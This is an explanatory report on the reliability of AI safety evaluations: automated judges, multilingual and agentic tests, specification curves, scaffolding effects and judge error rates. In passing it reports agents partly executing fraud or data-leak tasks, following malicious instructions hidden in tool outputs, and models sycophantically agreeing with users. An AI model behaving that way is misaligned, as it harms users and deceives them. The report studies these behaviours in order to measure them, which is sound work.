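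Some of these disagreements are mistakes by the judge, which missed the harmful part of the response. Others, perhaps including the DNA case, depend on how much detail counts as enabling harm, which the institutes had not fully settled. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer guidance on that question. The human labels were also imperfect, because most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same item again.

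The Cantonese results include a clear case of a changed question. The test's designers meant a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* to test for a copyright violation. Canada's institute labelled the responses under Canadian law, and T. S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright there since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for one. An annotator in a country where the poem was still protected could also have been right to give the same response the opposite label.

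The models also behaved differently across languages. When the institutes compared English responses with those in other languages, they attributed more than 80% of the mismatches in ratings to real differences in content and the rest to the annotators' subjectivity. Language is a condition of use, so evaluators should report these differences by language instead of treating them as noise.

Similar scores can also hide errors. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise, reports that the automated results at first looked fairly comparable across languages, but human reviewers then found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

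### Agents, ambiguous tasks and broken environments

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole exercise. One part tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. Depending on the language, one automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. These rates are higher than in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. The organisers had also begun keeping the judges' labels off the annotators' main sheet, so that the annotators would be less likely to follow them.

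One judge mistakenly classified a result as an outright refusal after writing that the agent had started the harmful task. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and paused to ask the user a question. Human annotators failed the agent for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Under the written criteria, which counted partial execution as a failure, these judges were wrong, but an evaluator who cared only about completed harm could reasonably have written different criteria. The annotators themselves disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

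The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. When the user's request was harmless, including when a tool returned a hidden malicious instruction, the agents did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspects that the agents were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Whether an agent caused harm and whether it recognised the danger are different estimands, and here they may have different answers.

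Chance mattered more in this exercise because the samples were small. The stronger agent passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of 156 tasks were separate samples, the gap would have a standard error of 5.6 points, so it could be due to chance. But the tasks were translations of one another, so comparing them pair by pair would probably give a smaller standard error.

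In the other part of the exercise, the institutes tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles. They ran each puzzle ten times, but the uncertainty in the success rates stopped falling after about five. Repeating the same puzzles also shows little about how the models would do on new ones.

Reading the transcripts revealed several faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. Seah and colleagues think that the affected puzzles were still solvable but that the success rates may be too low. The faults may also have distorted the comparison between the models, since signs of them were much more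 common in model F's failures.

An obvious fault is not always the cause of a bad score. Model E ran out of its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of puzzles, which looks like the problem Singapore had in the pilot. But when the institutes doubled the allowance, the model solved almost no additional puzzles. An evaluator who suspects a mistake should correct it and rerun the test before blaming it for the result.

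### What the network asks of evaluators

By 2026 the network had renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July as it completed its first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading.

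Much of the advice addresses problems that came up in the joint exercises. The network asks evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they begin, which guards against accidental differences in estimand. To catch mistakes, they should start with small trial runs, keep full logs of the model and the judge, and read transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results. They should check an automated judge against human labels on a representative sample and report standard errors or intervals. If they tune their prompts, they should use test items that don't count toward the final score.

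The network also asks evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and judges for all the outputs they compare, so that a change of judge doesn't create a false difference between two models. The rule doesn't specify which judge to use, so the company in the invented example could follow it with either judge A or judge C. The network suggests, but does not require, that evaluators consider several judges and measure how well the judges agree.

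The document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or propensity tests (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), all of which matter for safety interventions. The network notes that many of its practices also suit agents, and its members plan to give agents particular attention in further guidance. The document also does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for what an evaluator should conclude after following all its advice and still disagreeing with a colleague.

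### Did the soccer analysts answer the same question?

In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the analysts in the soccer study by Silberzahn and colleagues had mostly been answering different questions. Many people took the study as proof that competent analysts reach different answers from the same data, but Auspurg and Brüderl found at least four readings of the question about skin tone and red cards in the teams' reports.

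Some teams estimated the plain difference in red-card risk, which requires no control variables. Most looked for discrimination, meaning the difference that remains between players who are alike in other relevant ways, such as position. Others looked for the variables that best predict red cards, and a few tried unusual techniques to see what they would find. Including a variable that belongs in one of these analyses can distort the results of another.

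Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about discrimination and ran every combination of the control variables and codings they considered reasonable, 486 models in all. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31. The standard deviation fell from 0.45 among the original teams to 0.06. All 486 estimates were above 1, and 68% were statistically significant.

Part of that fall was bound to happen, because two people chose all the models, used one type of regression throughout and prepared the data only once. They concede that their method leaves out coding errors and differences in data preparation. But they also report that the standard deviation was 0.10 among the ten original teams that had clearly studied discrimination, which is a fairer comparison. Much of the original spread therefore seems to have come from the ambiguous question and a few extreme results.

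Auspurg and Brüderl also warn that a consistent answer can be wrong. For example, the data did not record how many minutes each player spent on the field. If darker-skinned players played slightly more, that might explain the whole effect, and all 486 models would share the error. Their later paper, *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, recommends ways to design many-analyst studies better.

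### When the question is fixed

Nick Huntington-Klein, Claus Pörtner and a large group of economists tested this explanation directly in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025). In the study, 146 teams estimated how much a US immigration programme had changed the share of eligible people who worked full time. Each team did the task three times, the first time with almost complete freedom. The second time, the organisers specified which groups to compare, partly in response to Auspurg and Brüderl. The third time, the organisers also supplied data they had already cleaned.

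The interquartile range of the estimates was 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The rise in the second round came largely from teams that did not fully follow the prescribed design. In this section's terms, prescribing a design removed some differences of method but introduced new mistakes. Even in the third round, when the teams had the same data and design, the interquartile range was still about three quarters of its original size, and the reduction in variance was not statistically significant.

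Auspurg and Brüderl could fairly reply that this question was much clearer than the soccer one from the start, so there was less ambiguity to remove. That would explain why fixing the design helped so little here, but not the remaining 2.4 points.

Data preparation deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In the first round, the teams' sample sizes had an interquartile range of 295,187 people, although every team used the same survey. In an earlier project led by Huntington-Klein (2021), seven analysts reproduced each of two published results, and no two reported the same sample size. A safety evaluator makes the same kind of choice when deciding how to handle duplicate prompts or unreadable verdicts.

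The experiments with AI analysts give some support to each side. Bertran and colleagues' agents still disagreed widely when the estimand was fixed and their analyses were audited. The dispute over trading volume among Gao and Xiao's agents is better evidence for Auspurg and Brüderl, because the hypothesis looked precise but left the estimand open by not specifying whether to measure volume in dollars or shares.

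### Which disagreements count against a claim

A disagreement counts most heavily against an intervention claim when evaluators have answered the same question with sound methods and still have different results. If the disagreement comes from a mistake, the corrected result should replace the faulty one, and the correction may help or hurt the claim. If it comes from chance, that is a reason for wider error bars or a larger test. If the evaluators estimated different quantities, the evidence counts only against a claim that is too broad. For example, if judge C counts only complete, usable help as harmful, the company could still claim that the extra training reduced harmful help in judge A's broader sense, but not that it reduced the most dangerous answers.

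The company has an incentive to call judge C's result a mistake. It might search C's logs carefully for errors and leave A's alone, and this one-sided search would bias the result even if every correction were valid. It should examine all three judges equally closely, and preferably decide what counts as an error before it knows which result each judge produced.

Gao and Xiao used a similar safeguard when they had AI agents check ten published management studies. One agent listed the choices open to an analyst, and a second decided which options were valid before any agent had computed an estimate. In three of the ten papers, the second agent rejected the option the paper had used for its main result.

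When nobody can find out why two evaluators disagree, it is safer to treat the difference as one of method, because the other explanations make it easy to dismiss an unwelcome result. Anyone who wants to exclude judge C's result should have to point to faulty code, a different definition of harm or a sample that was too small. If the company cannot do that, it should publish the +1 alongside the −10 and the −6.

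## Running every defensible analysis of a safety benchmark

The company in the invented example could vary both its choice of judge and how it treats unreadable verdicts. In a many-analyst study, such combinations are tried haphazardly, because each analyst picks whatever seems sensible. In a multiverse analysis, one team lists the choices, runs every defensible combination and reports all the results.

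### From a list of choices to a curve

Before analysing data, researchers exclude some cases and recode some variables, and each combination of reasonable options produces a different dataset and possibly a different result. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a finding that women's religiosity depended on a combination of fertility and relationship status. *Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)* (Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019) gives the finding's p-value as 0.012. This seemingly convincing result came from only one of the datasets the researchers could have built.

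Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve*. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two methods differ in how they display the results and in whether they test all the results together statistically. Both begin with a list of choices, and *Specification Curve* sets three criteria for keeping a specification on the list.

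A specification must be theoretically justified, meaning it estimates the quantity the claim is about. If judge C counts only complete, usable help as harmful, it measures a different quantity, and its results belong on a separate curve. A specification must also be statistically valid, which rules out analyses that treat near-copies of one request as independent. Finally, it must not be redundant, so the company can't list judge A twice with instructions that differ only by the position of a comma.

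Suppose the company finds that all three judges meet these criteria, and that there are three acceptable ways to handle an unreadable verdict: drop the response, count it as harmless or run the judge again. That makes nine specifications. If few verdicts are unreadable, the nine estimates will fall into three groups, one for each judge, near −10, −6 and +1. The company plots the estimates from lowest to highest with their intervals, and marks beneath each point which judge and which treatment of unreadable verdicts produced it. The curve jumps where the judge changes, while each treatment appears throughout the curve. This shows readers that the estimate depends on the choice of judge and hardly at all on how unreadable verdicts are treated.

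### Testing all the specifications together

A curve usually contains both significant and nonsignificant results. Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes a study of birth order and personality in which about 10% of the specifications gave a significant effect. Comparing this with the 5% expected by chance is misleading because the specifications use the same people, so their chance errors tend to occur together. If birth order had no effect, most samples would produce almost no significant specifications and a few would produce many.

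The researchers therefore shuffled the birth-order positions to create 500 datasets in which birth order could have no systematic effect. They ran every specification on each shuffled dataset and compared the resulting 500 curves with the real one. If many of the shuffled curves have at least as many significant results as the real curve, the real curve is not evidence of an effect.

The company could do the same by shuffling the labels "with extra stage" and "without extra stage" among its 2,000 responses, while keeping the three judges' verdicts on each response together. The median of its nine estimates is about −6. However closely the judges' errors are related, fewer than 1 in 500 shuffles would produce a median that far from zero. The company could therefore reject the idea that the training changed nothing, even though judge C found no detectable effect. HBS Research Computing Services'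 *Specification Curve Analysis* explains that the joint test does not require every specification to be significant. In this respect it is more lenient than extreme bounds analysis, an older method in which one contrary specification makes a result fragile.

But the joint test doesn't establish that the training made the model safer. If the training only changed the tone of the responses, and judges A and B mistook the new tone for caution, the comparison with shuffled data would give the same result. The test also doesn't determine whether the effect is closer to ten points or to one.

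### Why the share of agreeing specifications is not a probability

Six of the company's nine specifications show a significant reduction in harmful compliance. That share depends on how finely the analyst divides each choice, so it doesn't mean the claim has a two-in-three chance of being true. If the company added two reworded versions of judge A that gave similar results, 12 of 15 specifications, or 80%, would agree, but nobody would have learned anything new about the training.

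The share of supporting specifications also depends on the size of the test. With 100 requests per arm instead of 1,000, the standard error for judge A would be about 6 points, and even a ten-point reduction would not be significant. The share would probably fall from two thirds to none, even though the training would work just as well. A high share can also come from an error shared by all the specifications, as could have happened with the 486 soccer models that Auspurg and Brüderl ran without data on playing time.

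Including poor specifications can also distort the overall result. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, imagine five choices, each with a better and a worse option. Only one of the 32 possible specifications (3%) takes the better option every time, so the median across all 32 describes mostly bad analyses. They cite a study of teenagers' well-being that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. For one questionnaire, they put the reliability of a single item at about 0.14, compared with about 0.80 for the full set of 25. Such noisy measures tend to shrink an effect, so including thousands of them can hide an effect that a good measure would detect.

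Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend including alternatives on equal terms only when there is good reason to think them equivalent. If one option is known to be better, the analyst should use it. If nobody knows, the analyst can still run the grid but should present it as exploratory. A grid that varies the choice between judges A, B and C is therefore exploratory until the company has checked them against human labels.

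### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied specification curves to AI safety tests. Most such tests send questions directly to a model, but many products run the model inside a scaffold, software that structures calls to the model, for example by splitting a task into parts. Gringras asked whether safety scores from direct questions still hold inside a scaffold.

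The study used six models from six companies, as they stood in February 2026, and four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The third benchmark, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

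- In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the answers.

The 2,617 questions produced 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions in place of Gemini 3 Pro. That left 60,112 scored evaluations.

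Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences were smaller than two points, which Gringras had set in advance as the smallest difference that mattered. Under map-reduce, 68.6% of answers were safe, 7.3 points lower than for direct answers (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

To test whether the fall depended on the analysis, Gringras ran a primary curve that varied three choices. The analysis included all four benchmarks, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest and OR-Bench. It included all six models, all but Claude Opus 4.6, or all but DeepSeek. It either counted unreadable answers as unsafe or excluded them. All 18 combinations showed a significant fall in safety under map-reduce. The median odds ratio was 0.62, so the odds of a safe answer under map-reduce were 62% of the odds for a direct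 question. A broader exploratory curve varied nine choices across 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce. The estimated effect was a fall in safety in 249 of those 256 and was significant in 233.

The agreement of all 18 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two of the three choices concern which models and benchmarks to include, so the primary curve mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on any one of the models or benchmarks Gringras left out. The third choice, how to treat unreadable answers, is the only one about measurement. Gringras's plan listed 29 kinds of analytical choice, including six about scoring, and the two curves cover only part of that list.

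The share of specifications showing a significant effect can depend heavily on which specifications are in the grid. In the main analysis, the multi-agent scaffold reduced safety by a small but statistically significant 0.8 points, yet 74.2% of specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement.

### A fall that came partly from the test

Three of the four benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. When a model using map-reduce split such a question into sub-tasks, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in at most five of the inputs to any one of the three sub-tasks. The model answered the sub-tasks as if they were open-ended questions. In the last step it saw the full question again and had to turn those answers into a letter choice.

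Gringras then added the options to every sub-task and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers to direct questions and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, recovering 91% of its loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped. The missing options seem to explain much, but not all, of the fall on these two benchmarks, and the share varies greatly by model.

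A company that deploys map-reduce needs to know how it affects safety. But real users rarely attach a list of answers to their questions, so map-reduce usually has no options to lose, and part of the 7.3 points reflects the format of the test rather than the safety of the product. The 18 specifications could not have revealed this because they all used the same questions in the same format.

In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

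| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and could also change which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, but Opus 4.6 was in the open-ended one. Software read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate any change in the models' behaviour from the effect of the change in scoring. The negative result for general knowledge makes it less likely that the judge was lenient about everything, but it could still have been lenient about sycophancy.

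Averaging over models also hid large effects. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0% to 29.8%). The average change over the five models with usable sycophancy data was only 0.4 points, which would be of no use to someone deploying either model.

### Errors that a curve does not detect

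Some of the worst problems in Gringras's study were plain mistakes. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring software looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer. When a response began "I can determine that", the software scored the pronoun "I" as the answer. Fixing this bug reduced the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. In another case, the software left the answer options out of the prompt for the bias questions. Without "unknown" listed as an option, the models never chose it, and the frameworks appeared to make them far more biased.

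Both results had plausible explanations, and Gringras discovered the errors only by reading the raw prompts and responses. The specification curve did not catch the misread pronoun because a curve compares only the options researchers list, which do not include bugs.

In an earlier forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras wrote that two spurious results "almost made it into the paper". One was the 48-point gap. The other came from a common shortcut, searching responses for keywords that suggest a refusal. The October version of the study reports that an earlier draft had used such a method, contrary to the registered plan. Compared with an AI judge, the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one change in DeepSeek's behaviour was −14.2 points by keywords and +3.6 by the judge.

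Another weakness of the study, which more specifications can't fix, is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded from the results, the fall under map-reduce is still 5.6 points, but Gringras acknowledges that only a replication with independently built software could rule out subtler effects.

### How reliable is an overall safety score?

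Gringras also divided the variation in the 60,112 outcomes among its sources. The benchmark accounted for 15.1% of it, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Most of the rest was variation among responses from the same model, benchmark and scaffold. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. With direct questions, 90.8% of answers were safe on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. The scaffold's share is small because two of the three scaffolds had little effect on average and because opposite effects cancelled out. Scaffolds can still do harm, as DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

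Someone choosing a model might want one overall safety score, averaged over benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, G, measures how far such averages would keep the models in the same relative positions if the evaluator used other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. For four of each, it is

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(remainder)/16]

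V(model) is the variance of the models' underlying overall safety. The other terms measure how much a model's relative position changes with the scaffold, the benchmark or the combination of the two. Each is divided by the number of scaffolds, benchmarks or combinations in the average, because averaging over more of them cancels more of this variation. A G of 1 would mean that the differences between overall scores are entirely stable, and a G of 0 that they come entirely from the particular tests in the average.

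Gringras estimated G at 0.251, using the five models with complete data. The estimated V(model) was 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Dividing 0.00069 by 0.251 gives a variance of 0.00275 for the observed averages, or a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Three quarters of the variance between the models' overall scores therefore appears to depend on which tests were averaged. The largest source of this variance was that models tended to do well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

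With only five models, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the overall score could be worthless or quite good. The estimate also changes with the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini's incomplete data, and 0 on the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that nobody should use a single composite score to decide whether to deploy a model, and the width of the interval is enough to justify that conclusion.

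A low G doesn't mean the individual benchmarks are unreliable. Bias and sycophancy may be different properties, in which case there is little reason to average them. This coefficient also doesn't apply directly to an intervention claim, because it concerns differences between models. The company in the invented example would need the corresponding figure for the effect of its training, which would compare how much that effect varies across benchmarks with how much it varies across interventions.

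### Agents that list, screen and run the choices

A good multiverse analysis takes a lot of skilled work, but agents did most of it when Gao and Xiao checked ten management studies. One agent reproduced each paper's main result, and then others listed and screened the analyst's choices. The screening agent graded every option as valid, questionable or invalid under the three criteria of Simonsohn and his co-authors, and chose the method for testing significance. Two more agents ran the grid of analyses and checked its code. The median cost was $56 per paper.

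Across the ten papers, the listing agent proposed 1,857 options. The screening agent graded 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid. Crossing all the remaining options would have produced too many analyses, so each grid covered only the four to eight most important choices, for a total of 1,755 estimates. Gao and Xiao did not name the papers. Two of the papers contained claims that the system scored separately.

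| Study | Estimates | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| Paper B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| Paper C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| Paper D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| Paper D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| Paper E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| Paper F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| Paper F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% |
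| Paper G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| Paper H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| Paper I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| Paper J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

Most of the estimates had the published direction in ten of the twelve rows, but most were also significant in only two rows. In Paper C, for example, the estimates were, if anything, slightly larger than the published one. But the treatment applied to whole areas, and the paper had calculated its standard errors at a finer level. When the agents grouped the data by area, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. A safety evaluator who writes 1,000 requests from 50 templates can make the same mistake by treating them as 1,000 independent tests.

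The share of significant results was misleading for Paper J. Although 47% of its specifications were significant, 90 of the 91 significant ones also showed an "effect" before the treatment had taken place, so something other than the treatment had probably produced them. The share understated the support for Paper A, where only 30% of the estimates were significant but all 216 were positive and the agents' checks supported the study's design. The agents put the likely effect at about half the published size.

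Authors often did not discuss the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten papers also explicitly claimed a robustness that their own data did not support. One said that clustering standard errors by treatment made no difference, but every main result lost statistical significance when the agents did this.

The ten papers are not a random sample, so these percentages don't show how fragile management research is in general. Reviewing agents also found five errors in the agents' work that were serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and the system corrected them before reporting anything.

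### Whoever draws up the grid influences the result

The obvious objection to all these methods is that the analyst still chooses which analyses to include. A developer can include judges that favour its product, and a critic can include tests so insensitive that they would miss almost any improvement. The result then looks more authoritative than a single analysis because it rests on hundreds of them.

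Gao and Xiao's screening before estimation blocks the most direct form of cherry-picking, because nobody can reject an option after seeing an unwelcome result. It is less effective against someone who can guess the result. The company in the invented example may know from past projects that judge C seldom shows any benefit from the company's training, and could write a respectable-sounding rule that excludes C before the test begins.

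Screeners also disagree. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with a model from another company, the two systems gave the same grade to only 221 of 334 matching options, or 66%. Their verdicts differed on four papers, and in three of these the disagreement was about how to test significance. For the first outcome of Paper D, 78% of specifications supported the published claim in the original run and none did in the second, because the second system rated the number of treated units as too low for an informative test. For Paper H, support rose from 0% in the original run to 38% in the second.

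The screening in Paper A did not settle everything in advance either. Its 216 positive estimates were jointly significant (p = 0.035) in a test that compared the real date of a policy change with 172 false ones. With the original set of false dates, the p-value had been 0.09. During the code review, the system moved the false dates further from the real one because most of the nearby comparisons overlapped with it. The reason was good, but the test changed after the grid had first run. Another model later rejected this kind of test for the paper.

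Screening also cannot recover an option that nobody listed. In Paper I, the original system adjusted every specification for a trend that had begun before the treatment, and 10% of the specifications supported the published claim. The second system did not list that adjustment, and 46% of its specifications supported the claim. Gao and Xiao report that a missing option made the paper look better in every case they observed, but they note that it could also make a paper look worse.

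Screening before estimation is therefore worth doing, but it protects against selective reporting much better than against a biased or incomplete list. Improving the list requires more contributors. Gao and Xiao suggest pooling proposals from several AI models, and *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) sets out a procedure for collecting them from other researchers. The company could ask outside evaluators, including some who doubt its claim, to nominate judges before the test. It could then publish every option it rejected, with the reason, and run those separately. If the claim holds only when judge C is left out, readers can decide whether the reason for leaving it out is good enough.

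## How errors by automated judges distort measured effects

A company that wants to leave out judge C, or keep judge A, needs to know how often each judge is wrong and whether the errors are equally common for both versions of the model. Equally common errors only make an effect look smaller than it is, but errors that fall mostly on one version can produce an effect where there is none. Judge A's ten-point reduction might be an example.

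### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose everyone accepts one definition of harm, and let θ be the true rate, the share of responses that are harmful under that definition. A judge's true-positive rate, t, is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. The rate the judge reports, p, is then on average

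p = θt + (1 − θ)f

The first term counts the harmful responses the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to show how a judge's errors bias attack success rates.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 responses from the model without the extra training stage are harmful, and that judge A has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.15. It flags 180 of the 200 harmful responses and 120 of the 800 harmless ones, which gives the 30% in the original table. Judge A would flag 15% of responses even from a model that never gave a harmful one. It overstates the true rate whenever that rate is below 60%, the point at which false positives and missed harmful responses are equal in number.

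### Equal errors shrink an effect

If t and f are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm's reported rate from the other's gives

measured effect = (t − f) × true effect

The factor t − f, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. For judge A it is 0.75, so if training cut the true rate from 20% to 10%, the rate measured with judge A would fall from 30% to 22.5%, a drop of 7.5 percentage points instead of 10. The proportional reduction would shrink even more, from a half to a quarter, because false alarms make up so much of the measured rate.

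The measured effect keeps the right sign as long as the judge beats chance, meaning that its true positive rate, t, is greater than its false positive rate, f. A judge with a J (t − f) of 0.5 halves the measured effect but leaves the sampling noise about as large as it would be with a perfect judge, so a test needs roughly four times as many responses to detect the effect.

Equal errors could explain the gap between judges A and C only if C were a very poor judge. Taken at face value, A's ten-point reduction would mean a true reduction of 10/0.75, or 13.3 points. The largest reduction in judge C's 95% interval is 1.9 points. C's J would have to be about 0.14 or lower to shrink a 13.3-point reduction that much.

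### How a change of style can invent an effect

Suppose the extra training changed how the model declines but did not make it safer. Before the training, the model's harmless answers often discussed the dangerous subject at length without giving usable help, and judge A misclassified many of them as compliance. After the training, most of its harmless answers were short refusals, which judge A classified correctly.

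| Per 1,000 responses | Without extra stage | With extra stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful responses that judge A flags | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless responses that judge A flags | 120 | 20 |
| Rate that judge A reports | 30% | 20% |

The true rate is 20% in both arms, but judge A's false-positive rate falls from 0.15 to 0.025, so it reports 30% and 20%, exactly as in the original table. A larger test would only make this false ten-point reduction look more certain.

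This is differential judge error, in which the error rates differ between outputs produced with and without the intervention. If 0 marks the arm without the intervention and 1 the arm with it, the general relation is

measured effect = (t₀ − f₀)(θ₁ − θ₀) + θ₁(t₁ − t₀) + (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₀)

The first term is the true effect after shrinkage, and the other two come from the change in the judge's errors. When most responses are harmless, a change in the false-positive rate matters more than an equal change in the true-positive rate. In the example, the change in the false-positive rate has a weight of 0.8, and the change in the true-positive rate has a weight of 0.2.

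Differential error can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the training halved the true rate, from 20% to 10%, and judge C catches half of the harmful responses in each arm. If its false-positive rate rose from 2.5% to about 8.9%, the measured rates would be the 12% and 13% in the original table. Those measurements are compatible with both no improvement and a halving of the true rate.

A judge can also create a false difference between two systems when its overall accuracy is about the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce harmful outputs 50% of the time, and a judge that labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge reports a rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30%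 for the second.

In one published case, a research team noticed that its judges often misread a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. The same team scored two other Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so Sonnet looked safer. If both judges beat chance, and neither sampling error nor different definitions of harm explain the reversal, then at least one judge had different error rates on the two models, but the percentages don't identify which judge.

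### Apologies and other misleading features

Safety training often changes a model's style, so differential error is a practical worry if judges react to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different output style could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses it misses, by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. If the extra training had that effect on a judge and 20% of responses were harmful in both arms, the reported harmful-response rate would fall by 0.2 × 0.24, or 4.8 percentage points, which is most of the six-point reduction that judge B reports.

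The most detailed evidence on particular phrases comes from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025). It tested 11 judge models from five families on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. The judges chose the safer response in each pair or called it a tie.

One test paired two copies of the same response, with an apology added to the start of one. The apology did not change whether the content was harmful, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the apologetic copy, with a net preference (wins minus losses) of 97 points, compared with 83 for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology. Of the other two, Command R Plus was close to neutral, and the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points.

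The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models, as they would in an ordinary comparison. Adding an apology to every response from one model changed that model's win rate by more than two points with nine of the judges, and by as much as 15. Swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points. An evaluator can cancel the order effect by running each comparison in both orders. The effect of an apology is harder to remove because the apology is part of the model's answer, and apologising before complying does not make a model any less dangerous.

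These tests compared responses in pairs, so the 15 points can't be used directly in the formula for judges that label one response at a time. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024. But the errors would make a safety intervention look better than it is, and opening warnings similarly misled the judge in the institutes' multilingual exercise.

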